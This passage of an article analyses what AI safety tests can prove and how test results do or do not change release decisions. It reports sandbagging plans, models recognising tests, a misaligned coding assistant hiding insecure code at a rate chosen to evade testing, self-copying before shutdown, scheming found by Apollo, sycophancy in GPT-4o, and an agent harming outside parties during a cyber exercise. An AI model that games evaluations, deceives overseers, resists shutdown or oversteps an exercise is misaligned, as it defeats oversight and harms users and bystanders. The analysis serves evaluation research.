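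The characters weren't trying to hide anything, and the model didn't always play them convincingly. One "chaotic evil" character reported a warden's abuse of prisoners to the authorities, which Starace and Soule attribute to the model's safety training. The programs also did worse on characters played by other language models.

### How much a clean red-team result shows

Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behavior. Developers often report how often their attacks succeed, but Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a success rate on its own doesn't tell readers how much evidence a clean result provides. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure provokes harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. These are the procedure's hit rate and false-alarm rate. If n independent runs all come back clean, the weight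 of the evidence for safety is

n × log₂((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)) bits

If an attack succeeds at a rate of 0.9 on unsafe models and 0.1 on acceptable ones, a clean run is nine times as likely from an acceptable model and provides log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of evidence. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.85, a clean run is only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable model, and five clean runs together provide 2.92 bits. If both rates are 0.9, a clean run provides no evidence, even though the attack nearly always works on unsafe models.

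These bits measure the evidence from one particular result, so they differ from bits of expected information gain. If the prior probability of an unsafe model is 5%, one run of the first procedure has an expected information gain of 0.115 bits, while five runs of the second have less than 0.004 bits in total. The evaluator is very unlikely to get the 2.92 bits from the second procedure, because even an acceptable model has only about a 1 in 13,000 chance of five clean runs.

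Kaur also derives how much evidence a release needs. Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one, and let O₀ be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Release is justified if the odds after testing are at most 1/L, which is the release threshold in odds form. The clean result must therefore multiply the prior odds by no more than

τ = 1/(L × O₀)

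If a regulator treats a wrong release as 100 times worse than a delay and starts from even odds, τ is 0.01. Three clean runs of the procedure with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would be enough. A fixed list of prompts needs far more trials if harm is rare. Suppose the regulator wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers at some rate or at only half that rate. The number of clean prompts she needs is:

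| Higher harm rate | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. The calculation also assumes independent trials, but many test sets contain variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a set provides as much information as about 29% as many independent prompts. If a red-teamer sends a hundred prompts that each build on the last reply, the whole conversation counts as one trial.

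A test that produces a harmful answer can still be evidence for the safer hypothesis. Among 520 prompts, an evaluator would expect about five harmful answers if the rate were 1% and between two and three if it were 0.5%, so seeing only one makes the lower rate more likely.

To measure q₁, a laboratory needs a reference model known to be capable of the harm. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. The false-alarm rate, q₀, is even harder to estimate because it requires a model the evaluator knows is acceptable.

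### When the system recognizes the test

A system that recognizes a test may behave better than it would after release. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows Claude 3.7's reasoning during a biology test. The instructions said a high score would prevent the model's deployment. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that this looked like a test of its ethics and answered correctly.

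Such recognition has already made some results unusable. In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes tests of the model, Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime, because the model often said that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic suspected that the model also recognized the tests when it didn't say so.

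The problem persists in newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's awareness of being tested as significant and "not always verbalized". Evaluators therefore can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which the model mentions being tested.

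Recognition lowers the hit rate. Suppose a harmful system recognizes a share s of the tests and then behaves as a harmless one would. The hit rate becomes

(1 − s) × (original hit rate) + s × (false-alarm rate)

For a procedure with rates of 90% and 10%, and with the prior and payoffs of the worked example, the results are:

| Tests recognized | Hit rate | Expected information gain | Decision value |
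|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.115 bits | 3.55 units |
| 50% | 50% | 0.034 bits | 1.55 units |
| 90% | 18% | 0.002 bits | 0 |

If the evaluator measured the hit rate on a reference model that didn't recognize the test, she would use the first row regardless of how often the tested system recognized it. If that system did sometimes recognize the test, both criteria would overrate the test, and she would trust a clean result too much. At 50% recognition, a clean run provides 0.85 bits of evidence for safety by Kaur's measure instead of 3.17. If the harmful system behaved even more carefully than a harmless one, passing would be evidence of harm.

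Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it never writes deliberately insecure code. An aligned assistant always passes. The value of the tests depends on how a misaligned one behaves:

| Misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Expected information gain |
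|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1% of the time, tested or not | 0.004% | 0.004% | Nearly 1 bit |
| Recognizes every test | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Can't recognize tests and chooses how often to write insecure code | 37% | 27% | 0.43 bits |

In the last case, the assistant weighs the chance of getting caught against what it can do after release. It does best by writing insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. Given the losses in the worked example, the company should hold the assistant back in the second and third cases even if it passes, so the tests would have no decision value. In the first case, they would be worth nearly 5 units.

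The tests still help in the third case, because the assistant must produce security flaws less often to pass them. Over 10,000 uses, it would produce about 10, instead of the 100 in the first case. If the loss from a wrong release fell in proportion, from 100 to 10 units, the company could release the assistant after it passed. The tests would then be worth 3.2 units.

More tests don't always help. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that sometimes sees clear proof that it has been released. If such proof is common enough, the assistant does best by behaving well until it sees some, so it will pass any number of tests. If instead tests often contain clues that they are tests, and real use rarely contains clues that it is real, the absence of clues suggests real use. The assistant may then misbehave whenever it sees no clue, and more tests can catch it.

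Developers could try to remove the clues. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that how much a model's behavior can differ between tests and release is limited by how much its internal state reveals about which situation it is in. Training models to ignore such clues reduced bad behavior in three controlled settings, including one where a trigger made a model write insecure code. But the effects varied between models, and stronger training didn't always work better.

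### Other reasons for passing a test

A system can also pass because it doesn't notice the chance to misbehave. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits that give an AI model a task and a chance to weaken a control over itself, which the task doesn't require. In one scenario, the model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models never did, but only because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Their perfect scores are little evidence of what a more observant model with the same goal would do.

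Even knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict its behavior in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI whose goal is for patients to recover and which chooses between two treatments. Among the 40% of patients with a certain level of blood pressure, the second treatment always works and the first works half the time. Doctors then start giving every patient a drug that brings their blood pressure to this level.

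The AI might seem certain to choose the second treatment from then on. But patients who reach that level because of a drug may respond differently from those who reach it naturally, and an observer doesn't know what the AI believes about them. She can rule out the first treatment only if

P(that level, and the second treatment works) + P(that level, and the first treatment fails) > 1

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so she can't rule it out. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the sum can exceed 1 only when more than half of the observed patients have that level. She therefore learns least about conditions that are rare in testing. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the observer knows that something will change but not how, she can't rule out any action.

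A goal hypothesis may therefore need to include the system's beliefs as well as its goals. Otherwise, the evaluator can't get the likelihoods she needs from it.

### Some real tests on the two rankings

An evaluator can use the measured rates for a rough comparison if she fills in the missing ones. Suppose she keeps the prior and payoffs of the worked example and assumes that rates measured on trained models apply to her system. For the motive test, she also assumes that the four motives are equally likely and that none is harmful.

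| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected information gain | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and Soule's motive test | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.95 bits | 0 (assumed harmless motives) |
| Prasanna and colleagues' auditor, mildest prompt | 100% (assumed) | 47% | 0.052 bits | 0.54 units |
| AuditBench, raw texts to continue | 58% | 10% (assumed) | 0.046 bits | 1.95 units |
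| AuditBench, chat only | 35.5% | 10% (assumed) | 0.016 bits | 0.83 units |
| Prasanna and colleagues' auditor, prompt forbidding denial | 100% (assumed) | 92% | 0.006 bits | 0 |

The motive test ranks first by information gain and ties for last by decision value. The two criteria also rank the next two tests differently, as they did the invented trap scenario and the broad screen. Prasanna and colleagues' auditor gives slightly more information with the mildest prompt than the audit with raw texts does, but it raises so many false alarms that the audit with raw texts has over three times the decision value.

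That result depends on the assumed false-alarm rate of 10%, which may be too low for an auditor that makes ten guesses. If the real rate were above 30.5%, the audit with raw texts would have no decision value. If the rate were 10% but a harmful system recognized half of the audits, the hit rate would fall to 34% and the audit would be worth 0.75 units.

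## Records of tests that did or did not change a decision

A test's measured hit rate and false-alarm rate indicate how much it could improve a release decision. To judge whether it actually did, an outsider also needs to know what the company would have done without the test, and companies seldom publish that. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update and then gave an unusually full account of its decision to release it.

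### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

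OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the launch:

- Automated tests of the model's skills and behavior generally looked good.
- A small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.
- Expert testers had spent time talking to the model, and some said that its behavior felt slightly off.

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery. The company had tests for deception and hallucination, but it used them more to track progress than to block launches. It weighed the testers' unease against the good results from users and decided to launch, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

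The testers' remarks were evidence of a problem, but they didn't change the decision. A flattery test might not have changed it either, because OpenAI might have tracked a bad score without letting it block the launch. After the withdrawal, the company promised to let behavior problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measurement or testers' impressions. It also began adding flattery tests to its launch process. The promise gives these tests a decision value they might not have had before.

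In the worked example, the flattery test had no decision value because flattery was only a nuisance. OpenAI found that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and it linked the update's behavior to concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. An evaluator whose payoffs wrongly treated flattery as harmless would have calculated a decision value of zero for the test.

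The update's good reception in the trial with users may even have been evidence that it was flattering them. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says can favor agreeable answers. If users like 90% of flattering updates and 70% of other updates, for example, a good reception raises the odds that an update is flattering by a factor of 9/7. OpenAI took the good reception as a reason to launch.

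OpenAI restored the old version within days, so a better test could have prevented only the harm from those few days. The same test would be worth more before a release the developer can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

### Changes other than holding a model back

A test can also change what a company does before or after a release. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and advised against deploying it inside or outside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful to it. Anthropic attributed this behavior largely to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, a problem the company had not yet corrected. It released a later version.

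Apollo's result could be useful without leading to a long hold, because Anthropic could correct the model and then release it. But if Anthropic would have made the same corrections anyway, the result added little to this decision. It could still have been useful for checking whether the corrections were urgent.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests changed a company's decision if it would not have added the safeguards without testing. If it would have added them anyway, testing could have changed the decision only by giving a result reassuring enough to make them unnecessary. In that case, a test too weak to give that reassurance would have had no decision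 value, even if the safeguards were a good idea.

Some tests change how evaluators run later tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI gave the model internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

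The incident also shows that testing a capable agent can harm people who had nothing to do with the test, and this risk counts against running one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It argues, for example, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Only one of Anthropic's four arguments for the claim about missed misalignment is an assessment of these models' alignment. The others draw on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, and how it trained these models.

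According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

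A low reading is weak evidence that the risk is low if the method would probably report one even when the risk was high. For example, if a hypothetical assessment raises an alarm for 20% of harmful systems and 5% of harmless ones, and the prior probability of a harmful goal is 5%, as in the worked example, then no alarm lowers that probability only to 4.2%, while an alarm raises it to 17.4%.

The value of this assessment depends on what the developer would do without it. If a wrong release loses 100 units, the developer would release the system by default. An alarm would reverse that decision, so the assessment is worth 0.525 units even though it misses most harmful systems. If a wrong release loses 1,000 units, the developer would hold the system by default, and the assessment is worth nothing because a reassuring result is too weak to justify release.

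Limited capabilities can also make tests of a model's goals less valuable. If a model can do little damage, wrongly releasing it causes only a small loss, however bad its goals are. If that loss is small enough, no test result would stop the release, as with the developer that counted a wrong release as a loss of only 3 units. So when deciding about catastrophic risk, an evaluator who is sure that a model can't cause a catastrophe gains little from testing whether it would try to.

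That reasoning needs good evidence about capabilities, which is getting harder to obtain. Before Claude Mythos 5 was deployed, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks alone. After also considering past trends and some information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

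The tasks could still have been a sensible choice, because METR could have set the limit it wanted if the model had failed nearly all of them. But a test stops being useful once evaluators expect every new model to pass. The blog commentary reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached this point, known as saturation.

Some of the evidence that reassures reviewers arrives only after a model is released. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record could inform a decision to withdraw the model or release a similar one, but not the original decision to release it.

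METR has also questioned an argument without calling for a different decision. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered Anthropic's February report, which rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. It had much greater access to Anthropic's data when it later reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If crossing such a threshold triggers extra precautions, a test of whether a model has crossed it can be valuable even when everyone agrees that the overall risk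 is low.

### An agent whose evaluators reported more often than it changed

Companies also evaluate AI systems after release, when the decision is usually what to repair. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews and scored them against a checklist covering nine areas, such as delays and interruptions. The reviews produced new findings about every two weeks, but the firm made only three significant updates to the live agent in those five months.

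Zhang and Esposito prove that if repairs can't respond to what an evaluation finds, the evaluation has no value for reducing failures, however many interviews the reviewers score. More capacity for repairs can also lower its value. In their example, an agent has two possible faults. Exactly one is real, each is equally likely to be the real one, and it causes a loss of 10. Each repair costs 1:

| Repairs the firm can make | Expected gain without evaluation | Expected gain if it knows the fault | Value of knowing |
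|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

A firm that can make both repairs will fix the real fault anyway, so knowing which fault is real saves only the cost of the unnecessary repair.

At micro1, the rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% to a peak of 6.3% in early May, after an update on April 12, then fell to 2.5% by August 10. Zhang and Esposito interpret the spring increase as a problem that had been found but not yet repaired, although a fault in the recording system may have caused some of the apparent failures. There is little other evidence that the findings led to repairs. The log of code changes contains no references to findings, and 63% of the changes came within a week of reviewers signing off scores, about the share expected by chance. These results don't rule out an influence, because the same timing check detected the connection only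 37% of the time in simulations where a finding prompted every change, with delays of up to three weeks.

The reviewers also noticed a problem that the checklist didn't detect, much as OpenAI's testers had noticed something that the company's formal tests did not measure. The overall score for a version under development averaged 8.5 out of 10 until it began to fall in mid-May, and averaged 3.9 in the worst weeks, while the checklist scores barely changed. The problem never reached the live agent. Engineers reversed one of their changes in late June, but the log doesn't show whether they were responding to the reviewers or to their own tests.

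Evaluation results can also go out of date. The agent's performance sometimes shifted between logged updates, and Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks a result was too old to show whether a change as large as the biggest update had occurred. The estimate is rough, with a range of one to 21 weeks. A developer that releases a model long after testing it faces a similar problem if the model or its surrounding software has changed since.

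Because the firm evaluated the agent throughout, Zhang and Esposito could not measure what the program was worth, so they calculated what it would have to achieve to pay for itself. Reviewers cost $7,806 a month, and by September the firm was receiving 428 fewer complaints a month about interviews than expected from earlier patterns. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, the program covers the cost of the reviewers if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. At $25, it would need to have caused 73%.

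Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues argue in *From More to Better* (2026) that every evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making. They work at universities and at companies including Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic. They warn that each added evaluation makes the overall results harder to interpret, and they recommend asking what evidence from real users would change a decision.

A test can be useful without affecting a launch. A test of one debugging task may show developers what to fix, even if failing it would not justify holding back a coding agent. Netflix runs some experiments to learn about its users or its methods, knowing that it won't launch the tested feature whatever the result. Such tests have no decision value for the launch itself, but they can have value for later decisions. Chou and colleagues disagree among themselves about how to limit the growing number of evaluations.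 Some want better systems for running and inspecting them all, while others want to measure how closely each evaluation relates to the organization's main goals.

In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) suggest naming the decisions before choosing how to evaluate. Their example is a railway operator considering an AI tool to rank job applicants. Its staff would first write down decision points, such as whether to go ahead with a pilot, and the evidence they need.

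### Conservation and homeland security

People who manage endangered species sometimes calculate decision value explicitly. *Beyond expected values* (Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a plan to move 50 of 100 threatened frogs to a new site. If the site is free of disease, the total population should grow to 135. If it isn't, the population should fall to 55. The managers think both are equally likely, so moving the frogs gives an expected population of 95, and they would do better to leave the frogs where they are.

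A test for the disease has a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. After a positive result, the managers would leave the frogs alone, as they had already planned. After a negative result, which has a probability of 60.5%, moving the frogs gives an expected population of 117.2, a gain of 17.2. The test is therefore worth 0.605 × 17.2 = 10.4 frogs.

The expected information gain is 0.38 bits, but the more informative result does not change the managers' decision. A positive test reduces their uncertainty by 0.61 bits, because it makes them 92% sure that the site is diseased. A negative test reduces it by only 0.23 bits, because it leaves a 22% chance of disease, but that chance is low enough to justify moving the frogs.

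Akinlotan and colleagues propose reporting the chance that a test will change nothing, here 39.5%, alongside its expected value. A cautious manager might not want to spend scarce money on a test this likely to have no effect. But this chance can't replace the expected value. In another of their examples, managers can release ten captive turtles as a trial before a much larger release. The best trial has a 94% chance of improving the plan for the larger release, but raises the turtles' expected survival by only 3%.

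Kleinmuntz and Willis did a similar calculation for the US Department of Homeland Security on protecting sites in California from terrorism. The state has hundreds of critical sites, too many to analyze in detail, so experts quickly rated how likely an attack on each site was and how much damage it would do. The analysts combined these ratings with data on the costs and effects of protective measures.

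At sites where the measures were clearly worthwhile or clearly not, a detailed analysis was worth nothing because it would not change the choice, as with some of the possible findings in Jackson and colleagues' traffic-pollution example. At borderline sites the analysis had some value, but never more than $1.1 million, although the experts put the worst possible loss at $6 billion.

The highest value rose to $840 million when the analysts assumed that nobody could protect a site without a detailed analysis. Most of that was the value of the protection itself. A rule requiring testing before release can inflate the apparent value of a test in the same way. In the worked example, such a rule would make even the flattery test seem worth 4.5 units, because running it would allow a release worth that much.

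### What a count of changed decisions would miss

Decision value is judged before anyone knows the result, so how often a test has changed a release is not a good measure of it. The frog test would be worth running even if it came back positive and the managers kept to their plan. In the worked example, the broad screen is the best of the four tests, yet the agent passes it 81% of the time, and the evaluator then releases the agent as she would have done without the test.

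A changed decision isn't always a better one either, since most of the broad screen's flags are false alarms.

Published cases are also a poor sample. A system card normally accompanies a release, so a test that stops a model from being released may leave no public record. OpenAI explained its launch process after a visible failure, and a company whose tests worked would have had less reason to do so. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it removed nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check how much each piece of evidence contributed to them.

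Better records would make it easier to tell which tests matter. Zhang and Esposito recommend noting at the time which finding prompted each change, and varying how much evaluation an agent gets. Chou and colleagues want records to include inconclusive and abandoned experiments, so that successes and memorable failures don't dominate. Before running a test for a release decision, an evaluator could also write down what the company plans to do.
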